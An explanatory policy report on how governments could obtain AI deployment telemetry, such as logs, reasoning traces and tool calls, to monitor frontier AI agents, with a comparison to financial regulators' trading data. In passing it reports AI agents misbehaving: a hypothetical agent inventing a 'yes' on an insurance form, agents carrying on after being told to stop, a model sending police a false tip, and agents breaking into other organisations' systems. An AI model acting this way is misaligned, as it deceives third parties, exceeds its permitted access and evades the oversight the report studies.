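# Government access to deployment telemetry for monitoring frontier AI behaviour

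## What deployment telemetry is and who holds it

Deployment telemetry is the records created while an AI model is in use. These include the inputs that people and programs send to the model, the model's outputs and actions, the times and accounts involved, and any flags that safety software adds. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold most of these records for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government that wants to know how these models behave outside the laboratory owns neither the models nor the logs, so it has to get the records from someone else.

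In finance, brokers and exchanges hold the records of who bought and sold what. Regulators require firms to report suspicious trading, and also collect order and trade data so they can search it themselves. How far either practice could apply to AI depends on what the AI records contain and where they are held.

The records matter most for AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Each action an agent takes on outside software, such as opening a web page, sending an email or running code, is called a tool call. Many models also write out their working before they answer or act, in text called a reasoning trace. An agent's log is closer to a record of conduct than a chatbot's conversation log is, because it includes actions that affected other people's property and systems.

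Developers and government institutes already test frontier models before release. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that these tests cannot be enough, because risks arise when real people and institutions use a model, and because connecting a model to new tools can extend its abilities in ways nobody predicted. It is a position paper based on argument and comparisons with drug and transport safety, with no new measurements. The companies have since given the more concrete reason that some misconduct does not show in any single exchange. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier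 models* (2026) adds the case of an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop. Testers can look for both before release, but only records of use can show whether either is happening.

### Totals, events and content

A request for "the data" can mean three very different things. Aggregate statistics are totals, such as the number of browser sessions that agents ran in October. Event metadata records each event without the words exchanged, for example that an account called the browser tool on a particular web address at 09:04, with no safety flag. Full content is the instruction, the reasoning trace, the screenshots and the text the agent typed.

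Stein and colleagues list, in a table, data points that governments could start to request, with a use, a drawback and a precedent for each. Most are aggregates: the size of the user base, usage by industry and region, minutes of downtime, and how many requests a model declined and how many accounts a company closed. Only the anonymised chat logs would clearly include full content. Users would have to agree to share them, and Stein and colleagues warn that people who know they are sharing make a skewed sample. Only one row, "degree of tool use", covers agents. The table lists it as a way to judge how autonomously a system could operate, with the drawback that the choice of tools may be a trade secret.

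That selection suits the paper's purpose, which is to trace broad effects such as discrimination in hiring or over-reliance on AI in critical sectors. It is less suited to policing individual agents because, apart from incident reports, the table includes almost nothing about single events, which is where an investigator would look for an agent that had misbehaved.

### One errand and its records

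In a hypothetical case, a homeowner with a leaking roof types into an errand-running app, "Ask the roofing firm in the next town for a quote." This is an ordinary task. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists contacting businesses for quotes through public forms among its examples. A small firm built the app and rents the model inside it through a large cloud provider. A third company developed the model.

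The app adds its own standing instructions, the homeowner's name and telephone number, and a list of tools the model may use, then sends everything to the cloud provider, where the model runs. The model writes a short reasoning trace and then a tool call, which at this point is only a line of text naming a tool and a web address. The app reads the line and opens the page in a browser. A screenshot goes back to the model as new input, the model writes another tool call, and the cycle repeats for perhaps a dozen rounds. The form has a required box for whether the building is insured. The homeowner never mentioned insurance, but the model ticks "yes". The app shows a confirmation button, the homeowner taps it without reading, and the form is submitted.

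| Party | What it may hold about the errand | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Application developer (the app firm) | The homeowner's account and instruction, each tool call and its result, the screenshots, the tap on the confirmation button | Any view of how the same model behaves in other firms' apps |
| Cloud host | Every request and reply, with times, the app firm's account and any safety flags | The homeowner's account; direct evidence that the browser carried out the last tool call |
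| Model developer | Possibly nothing, if the cloud host keeps the data; otherwise whatever the host would hold | The same things as the host |
| The roofing firm's website | Times and network addresses of the page visits, and the form with its false "yes" | The instruction, the reasoning trace, and any sign that the homeowner did not supply the answer |

The website's operator has the false statement but cannot tell that a machine made it up. The app firm and the cloud host could find out, but they have no reason to look. An investigator would have to join records from at least two companies to establish what happened, and those records would need fields that link them.

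The first three parties come from the supply chain that Stein and colleagues describe, in which model developers supply hosts, hosts supply application developers, and application developers supply users. Separate companies can fill these roles, or one company can fill them all. Microsoft hosts a model made by the French developer Mistral, Duolingo built a language-learning product on OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT. An agent also involves a party outside this chain, the website or other system it acts on.

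When one company fills all the roles, a single log can cover the errand from the instruction to the last click. The website's operator may also be able to tell which service sent a request. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, ChatGPT's cloud browser cryptographically signs each web request so that a site can verify where it came from. The programmer Simon Willison examined the same kind of signature on traffic from an earlier OpenAI product, ChatGPT agent, and judged it a reliable way to recognise the agent. The signature does not identify the person who gave the instruction.

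Developers see less when customers run the tools themselves. Anthropic's *API and data retention* classes its browser, computer-use and command-line tools as client-side, meaning that the actions take place on the customer's machines. Anthropic receives the model's requests to act and whatever results the customer's software sends back. Customers' records can also be incomplete. Business users of ChatGPT agent could download compliance logs of their employees' conversations, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for the now withdrawn product, warned that the logs would not include individual agent actions or the chain of thought.

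### How long the companies keep records

The periods below are the companies' stated policies as of late 2026. OpenAI's come from its developer documentation and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's come from two help pages, *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *How long do you store my data?*, and from the Anthropic documents already named. Google's come from its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). "API" means the interface through which other companies' software calls a model.

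| Service | Ordinary retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses: up to 30 days | Longer where the law requires it or to prevent harm; stored agent data lasts until the customer deletes it |
| Claude, consumer plans | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Longer for legal and policy reasons |
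| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Flagged content: up to 2 years |
| Gemini apps | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours if the user turns activity-saving off; up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read |

Providers usually keep business traffic for 30 days. An investigator who hears of an incident six weeks later will find that the ordinary API records have been deleted, unless a safety system flagged them or the customer kept a copy. Anthropic keeps some records far longer. Its Compliance API, which lets employers inspect their staff's use of Claude, includes transcripts of coding sessions on employees' own machines, and Anthropic stores those for six years by default. OpenAI keeps the equivalent logs for 30 days, and customers need to download them to keep them longer.

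The contents of the telemetry vary as much as the periods do. Google says it collects the model's "thinking steps", screen captures, and cookies from the remote browser that Gemini operates, so it has both the model's reasoning and its actions for Gemini users. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment, so an authority that asked Anthropic for it could be asking the wrong company.

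### Where records are missing or out of reach

Under a zero data retention contract, the AI company does not keep a customer's inputs and outputs once the model has replied. Some metadata remains. Even under these contracts, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that score traffic for signs of misuse.

In 2026 these contracts conflicted with the need to watch for patterns across many requests. From 9 June Anthropic required 30 days' retention for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability, on every platform that offers them. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found that hard to accept. On 19 August OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared with Anthropic's policy. On 1 September Anthropic's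 *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a design similar to OpenAI's, and by December Anthropic's documentation listed it as an available arrangement.

Both systems leave the content in storage that the customer controls, and both run automated checks across related interactions. OpenAI has also planned a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. When OpenAI's system finds something, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI learns only the alert's category and severity. Anthropic's system sends its flags straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them.

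For a government, this changes where the evidence is held more than whether it exists. A bank's agents may leave a complete record, but it sits in the bank's cloud account under the bank's encryption keys. An authority that wanted to compare agents' behaviour across a thousand such customers would have to approach each one separately. Developers can still keep some content. Anthropic may hold flagged content for up to two years whatever the contract says, and OpenAI reserves the right, after notifying particular customers in writing, to retain and read suspicious content when investigating severe risks.

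How a customer builds an agent also affects what the AI company retains, so two agents that do identical work may leave it with very different records. Anthropic's Managed Agents, which run on Anthropic's own systems by default, do not qualify for zero data retention, and neither does OpenAI's agents interface. A customer who builds much the same agent from plain model requests and its own browser can have a zero-retention contract.

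Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, leave a gap that is harder to close. Much open-weight use still runs through cloud providers, which, as Stein and colleagues point out, receive and process the usage data. When the models run on privately owned hardware, the hosts are small and scattered, so collecting data from them at scale would be difficult. If the homeowner's errand had run on a home computer, the only record outside the house would have been on the roofing firm's web server, and home-made agents don't have to sign their requests.

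Internal deployment, a company's use of its own models inside the company, leaves a different kind of gap. The records may be richer than in any other setting, since one company is developer, host, application developer and user, but no outsider holds any of them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that this matters despite the small number of users, because companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let these models read private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs. Internal use also generates none of the user complaints, academic study and press coverage that help a regulator decide where to look when a product is on public sale, so information comes out only when the company chooses to disclose it. The paper contrasts this with American nuclear power, where inspectors work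 on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Some recent laws do require companies to report on internal use, though in summary form.

### Event reports, on-request access and continuous feeds

A government can obtain telemetry in three ways. A company must file an event report when it finds that something has gone wrong. On-request access lets an authority demand particular records from a company. A continuous feed requires a company to send records of all covered activity to an authority or a shared database.

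Suppose the agent's invented "yes" was not an accident, and the same model was making false declarations on thousands of forms through dozens of apps. Event reports would reveal this only if some company noticed the pattern and judged it serious enough to file. Stein and colleagues warn that a company required to report the misuse it finds has a reason to find less of it. On-request access would let an authority check for itself, but only if it already suspected something and asked before the thirty days ran out. For internal deployment, the first condition is hard to meet. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, since oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. A continuous feed doesn't depend on a tip-off or the company's vigilance, but it gives the authority a great deal of data on innocent activity, including the homeowner's.

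How serious that drawback is depends on how detailed the data is. A feed can consist entirely of aggregates. British payment companies, for example, send regular totals to the Office for National Statistics, an arrangement that Stein and colleagues suggest as a model for AI. A feed could also carry event metadata, with full content available only on request. Under zero data retention, an AI company can still pass on metadata and report any safety flags it still holds, but it cannot hand over conversations it never kept.

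## The legal routes by which a government can obtain the data

No American or European law yet requires AI companies to send a government a continuous feed of agent records. The US federal government relies mostly on agreements that companies can leave. California has an incident-reporting law in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union also requires incident reports and has stronger powers to question companies afterwards. To get the logs themselves, an authority usually has to use a warrant, a lawsuit or another general-purpose power that long predates AI agents.

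### Voluntary agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the department has since renegotiated both and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let officials evaluate a model before release and again afterwards.

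In both cases the officials study the model, not its customers' use of it. CAISI could test whether a model tends to invent answers on web forms, as the agent in the roofing errand did. But it would need logs to learn how many real forms the model had falsified, and the agreements, as Axios describes them, don't guarantee access to any.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invites developers to give federal agencies access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order also creates a clearinghouse for information about AI-related cyber threats. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology vendor, expects this to affect how incident data passes between industry and government. The model sharing is voluntary and does not cover records of use.

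The White House has not published the detailed framework for this sharing. *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said that officials showed companies the final text in early August and did not let anyone scan or photograph it. The text contained no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release, and it did not settle which models count as frontier models. According to one source, the government's position was that companies would know when they were making one.

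"Voluntary" needs some qualification, because a company that has seen the administration restrict Anthropic's models may hesitate to refuse an informal request for logs. Ten days after the order, the administration used export controls to direct Anthropic to limit its Mythos and Fable 5 models to US citizens, which would have excluded foreign nationals on the company's own staff. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) traced the decision partly to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The directive concerned who could use the models, not records of their use.

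The other voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for artificial intelligence.) Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of all three.

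Someone therefore has to read the telemetry, but the reports go to the company's own board, and no government office is listed as a recipient. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirement. It acknowledges that the measures might eventually belong in law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, on social media on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed the groups that the Force would consult, from AI companies to religious organisations. The News International's *Trump's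 Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted on 5 October that Trump had not said what powers it would have. Such a task force can coordinate agencies, but it cannot fine a company or seize its records unless a statute gives that power to the Force or to one of its members.

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems, the Force's leaders said in a statement to the whole industry that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full text in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and observed that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. The statement also does not define "incident" or cite a statute. Its closest thing to a legal basis is a reference to a memorandum of understanding with the frontier companies,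 presumably the accord signed ten days earlier.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report when their agents break out of their intended limits. A company that kept quiet about such an incident would therefore have defied the White House without clearly breaking a federal reporting law.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. This began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The leaders commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover topics including "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They assigned Michael to design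 a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

The most specific federal text came a day later from the National Security Agency, the federal standards institute NIST, and CISA, which handles civilian cybersecurity. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes their voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate advanced agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider's malicious instructions were the main cause. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

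The practices ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what the agents did, and set up channels for sharing information with the three agencies. A company that follows them will at least have a usable record if an investigator later seeks it. But the practices apply to training and evaluation, so they do not cover an agent that goes wrong while working for a paying customer.

Hoefer also points out a problem with any reporting scheme: a frank report gives plaintiffs and prosecutors evidence of what failed and when the engineers knew. The Force seems to have accepted this. In mid-November it urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that disclose critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post from the software company Emergent. About five weeks earlier, the government had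 called notification compulsory. Officials reportedly thought that existing enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing information. Michael was still working on the reporting protocols.

### Event reports under state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and then gives public bodies some means of checking.

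A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's files or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the act reserves that term for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

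An agent that ticks "yes" on thousands of insurance questions would fall far short of the standard. Fischer and Presta found that no agent breakout to date had clearly met it, including those that involved breaking into other organisations' computer systems.

Even when an incident qualifies, the state receives little data. The report must give the date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The state receives the company's description of the log rather than the log itself, and could not tell from the report if the description left something out.

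Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they agree on another schedule with the office. This is the only part of the California law that provides information regularly rather than in response to an incident. The summaries stay confidential. As Kwon and Casper note, the summaries do not include the underlying evaluation data, and the law provides no way to verify them independently.

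New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. They cut the reporting period to 72 hours but, according to Fischer and Presta, use essentially the same definition of an incident. New York can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also requires developers to register. Kwon and Casper consider this an improvement on California because the state will know which companies it is supervising, though not which systems they run internally.

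The shorter deadline has a limited effect because it starts only when the company discovers the incident. In one case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, the company noticed in late September, and the police learned of the error in early October. A 72-hour rule would have shortened only the time between the company noticing and the police finding out, and most of the delay came before that.

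### Bills and proposals in Washington

Several bills would create a federal reporting duty. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. The department would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. It would also decide which models the law covers and set the reporting thresholds, after consulting developers and other experts.

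Moran's bill could cover more than the state laws, since it would include "dangerous capabilities" even if they have not hurt anyone. The difference would depend on the thresholds. If Commerce copied California's definition, it would receive very few reports.

Senator Mark Warner has introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which aims to improve how the government tracks and processes AI security and safety incidents. The FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors include Representative Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. This power would apply to the model itself, but officials would still need evidence for the finding, and records of the model's conduct would be an obvious source.

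Other proposals concern internal deployment. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) presents it as a way to give the federal government a closer look at that work while Clayton's task force decides how to deal with developers. The think tank IFP wants Congress to require transparency about the risks of automated AI research, as well as incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Either proposal would give the government more information about internal use, which generates no customer complaints. However, a duty to disclose how a company uses its agents would fall far short of requiring it to hand over records of what they did.

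### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. By default, the category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Kwon and Casper add that incident reporting applies across a model's lifecycle, which helps it cover internal use.

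A voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the large developers have signed, defines "undue delay" in days. A signatory has two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The report should include an analysis of the cause that describes the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. A European report can therefore contain parts of the actual record, chosen by the company, whereas a Californian one needs only a summary.

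The first real test began in October 2026, when the AI Office opened an investigation after judging a disclosure from OpenAI insufficient. OpenAI had told the office that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Fischer and Presta explain that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious injury, disrupts critical infrastructure, breaches fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment. The break-in arguably did none of these. Commission guidelines include cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

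### Records on request

Article 91 of the act allows the Commission to require a provider, even when there has been no incident, to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess whether it is complying. The Commission sets a deadline in each request, and a provider that refuses or gives false answers risks the same fines as for a missed incident report. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model through an API or by inspecting source code.

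The office could probably use Article 91 to demand agent logs if it needed them to decide whether the provider had tracked incidents properly, as it might in the OpenAI case. It would have a weaker argument for demanding them just to see what agents were doing. The provider could not supply records that it never kept, or that sit in a customer's own cloud account.

Another part of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them to record events automatically, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and give national authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request. The act originally set a starting date of August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027 for uses such as job screening. An agent that fetches roofing quotes would not count as high-risk, but these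 rules show how a legislature might give authorities access to agent records.

American authorities have no equivalent for AI, though the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill, would let officials request code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper object that officials would already have to know which company to investigate.

In the meantime, the FTC may have the most useful existing power. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer detailed questions without suspecting them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, about companion chatbots. When the commission suspects an unfair or deceptive practice, it can also issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that covers electronic records and that a court can enforce. Because Ferguson helps to lead the Super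 Intelligence Force, the Force has ready access to this power.

Prosecutors have broader powers under the Stored Communications Act. Within constitutional limits, they can generally obtain basic account details with a subpoena and the content of communications with a warrant. While they seek the warrant, they can also require a provider to preserve the data it already holds for 90 days, and can renew the request once. This is important when ordinary API logs are deleted after 30 days.

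A warrant requires probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and an agent acting on its own may not have committed one. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta point out that when an AI system acts by itself, there may be no clearly responsible party. Warrants are therefore much better suited to cases in which a person used an agent as a tool than to the unprompted misconduct that worries the White House.

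*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawsuits are the administration's preferred way to keep AI safe. Lawsuits can produce a great deal of data through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, and that November to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. No other route described here has produced full content on that scale, and a government that sues can also use discovery.

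Discovery is slow, however. The newspaper filed its case in December 2023, almost two years before the second order. Discovery also requires a claim that survives to that stage, and the experts in Stanciuc's report doubt that US law covers rogue agents.

Finally, a government can write access into its contracts. The US Defense Department's standard cybersecurity clause already requires contractors that handle sensitive defence information to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. They must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give the department access for forensic analysis on request. An agency that buys AI agents could demand their complete logs on similar terms and cancel the contract if the supplier didn't comply. This would provide data only about agents that work for the government.

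### What a continuous feed would require

California's requirement for quarterly summaries is the closest thing to a standing duty to report, so a statute that created a telemetry feed would have to establish most of the necessary rules and procedures.

The statute would have to put the duty on whoever holds the records. The state incident laws apply to developers, but in the roofing errand the developer might have held nothing, while the app firm and the cloud host held nearly everything. A law that named only developers would miss much of the activity and give companies a reason to push storage onto their customers. The statute would also have to set a minimum retention period and specify whether zero data retention contracts exempt a customer's traffic or only limit the feed to metadata. It would need to cover internal deployment explicitly and define it in a way that does not let the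 company decide when research becomes use.

Congress would also have to decide who receives the data. California's Office of Emergency Services prepares for disasters, and CAISI tests models but has no power to regulate. IFP proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, but this would fund an expansion of its present work and does not include a national database of agent activity. Whichever body Congress chose would need authority to check the feed against companies' own systems, and penalties for gaps and false entries. Otherwise it would be relying on the companies' accounts, as the states do now. It would also need rules on confidentiality and on how other agencies could use the records, and an agreement with the states so that companies did not have to build several different feeds.

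The EU's Digital Services Act sets a comparable requirement for online platforms. All but the smallest must send a Commission database their decisions to remove or restrict content, with reasons and without users' personal data. The comparison is limited because those decisions are the companies' own and are recorded in a fixed format, while agent activity is far more varied and belongs partly to the customer. A more modest first step might be to extend California's quarterly summaries to external use and require counts of how many agent sessions ran, how many the safety systems flagged, and how many of those somebody investigated. An authority could not use these counts to catch an individual agent, but they would give it some idea of where to use the powers it already has.

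### The routes compared

The table gives the position in December 2026. The last column refers to the logs themselves, as opposed to a company's description of them.

| Route | Who supplies what | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty | Raw logs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Five developers: access to models | Agreement | None in law | None | No |
| June 2026 executive order | Willing developers: access to models | Upcoming release | Up to 30 days before release | None | No |
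| White House Accord | Six signatories: reports to their own boards | Standing commitment | None | None | No |
| Super Intelligence Force statement | All AI companies: notice of incidents | Any "incident", undefined | Immediately | None named | No |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: short incident report; large ones also send risk summaries on internal use | Critical safety incident; summaries need no trigger | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk; summaries quarterly | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | No |
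| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developers: incident report | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | In New York, up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| House AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers that Commerce selects: incident report | Dangerous capability, breach or safety incident | 7 days | Not yet law | Not as described |
| EU serious-incident duty | Providers of systemic-risk models: report with cause | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Excerpts |
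| EU AI Office requests | Providers of general-purpose models: documents and information | Need to assess compliance | Set in each request | As above | Possibly |
| EU high-risk system rules | Providers: automatic logs | Reasoned request | Set by the authority | Fines | Yes, for these systems |
| FTC orders and demands | Companies: answers, documents, electronic records | Commission inquiry or suspected unfair practice | Set in each order | Court enforcement | Yes, by investigative demand |
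| Subpoenas and warrants | Whoever holds the records | Criminal investigation; probable cause for a warrant | Set in each order | Contempt of court | Yes, with a warrant |
| Discovery | Parties to a lawsuit: relevant evidence | A claim that reaches discovery | Set by the court | Court sanctions | Yes |
| Government contracts | Contractors: whatever the contract specifies | Contract terms | 72 hours for defence cyber incidents | Loss of contract, damages | Yes, if the contract says so |

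## How financial regulators obtain and link trading data

American securities regulators use all three modes of access. Banks and brokers file event reports about suspicious customers, investigators demand records of particular trades, and a continuous feed sends nearly every order in US stocks and listed options to a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). For decades before the CAT, regulators relied on reports, requests and a patchwork of partial records.

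The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency in charge of these markets, relies on self-regulatory organisations (SROs) for much of the daily policing. By law, every stock exchange is an SRO and must make its members obey both securities law and the exchange's own rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees most American brokers, is also an SRO. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), which opened a review of the whole system in April, lists 26 exchanges alongside FINRA. Most SROs are profit-making businesses, and the SEC regulates them too.

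### Reports that firms must file

A suspicious activity report (SAR) often begins with an alert from a broker's surveillance software. The software checks each customer's activity for patterns that the compliance staff have chosen, such as money that arrives in an account and leaves the next day, or large orders that a customer keeps cancelling just after trading in the other direction. An analyst then reviews the account's history, any earlier alerts and what the firm knows about the customer, and either closes the alert with a note of the reasons or passes it to a senior compliance officer, who decides whether to file a SAR.

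American banks and brokers must generally file a suspicious activity report when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it is connected with a crime. They have 30 days from detecting the facts behind the suspicion, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. It includes names, account numbers, dates, amounts and a written explanation of what happened and why it seemed suspicious.

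FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year and does not investigate each one. It keeps them in a database that police, prosecutors and regulators can search. A report may go unread until an investigator looks up a name and finds that three banks have filed reports on the same person. The firm must keep its supporting records for five years and supply them to the authorities on request, so investigators can check the firm's description against the documents.

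The firm must not tell the customer about the report, and federal law shields the firm from civil claims for having filed it. This shield partly addresses Hoefer's worry that a frank AI incident report gives plaintiffs evidence. But a bank is usually reporting someone else's misconduct, while an AI developer that reports a rogue agent is reporting its own product, and the people most likely to sue are those the agent harmed. A similar shield for AI companies would therefore reduce those victims' legal recourse.

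Britain and the EU have a separate report for market abuse, the suspicious transaction and order report (STOR), which has existed in its present form since July 2016. Brokers and trading venues must file one without delay once they have a reasonable suspicion of abuse, whatever the sum involved. The duty also covers orders that never led to a trade, including cancelled ones. The rules require some human analysis, so firms cannot rely entirely on software.

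Firms send STORs to the national regulator, which in Britain is the Financial Conduct Authority. Its staff can compare the report with trading data they already hold and ask the firm for more. Firms must also keep, for five years, their analysis of suspicious cases they examined but decided not to report. If the regulator learns of the abuse from another source, it can ask to see why the firm didn't report it. None of the AI incident laws, as described in the previous section, requires a company to keep such a record.

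As with the state AI laws, all these reports depend on someone at a firm noticing something. A broker can also report only activity it can see, and a customer who wants to avoid attention can open accounts at two brokers.

### Blue sheets

Regulators were requesting trading data from brokers long before the CAT existed. For several decades, when they wanted to know who had traded a particular stock, they sent brokers questionnaires on blue forms, which people in the industry still call "blue sheets". In the late 1980s, as trading volumes climbed, the SEC and the SROs replaced the paper forms with an electronic request system, and in 2001 the SEC wrote that system into a rule.

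When a company's shares jump after a takeover bid, an investigator may want to know who bought them the week before. A daily report from the clearing house, which settles trades between brokers, lists each clearing firm's number of trades and volume in each stock, so the investigator can decide which firms to ask. According to the SEC, the firms' blue-sheet replies must include the date, price and size of each trade, the account number, and the venue. For a customer's trade, the firm adds the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer, and the date the account opened. The employer's name might be enough to suggest where the buyer got the tip.

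The same system handles requests about large traders. Anyone whose trading in listed securities reaches two million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times either amount in a month, must register with the SEC. The SEC issues an identification number, which the trader must give to every broker it uses. The number helps investigators follow large traders from firm to firm, but smaller customers don't have one.

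Blue sheets record only completed trades. They omit orders that a customer changed or cancelled, and the route an order took through the market. This makes them useful against insider dealing, where the offence is the trade, but much less useful against manipulation that works through orders alone.

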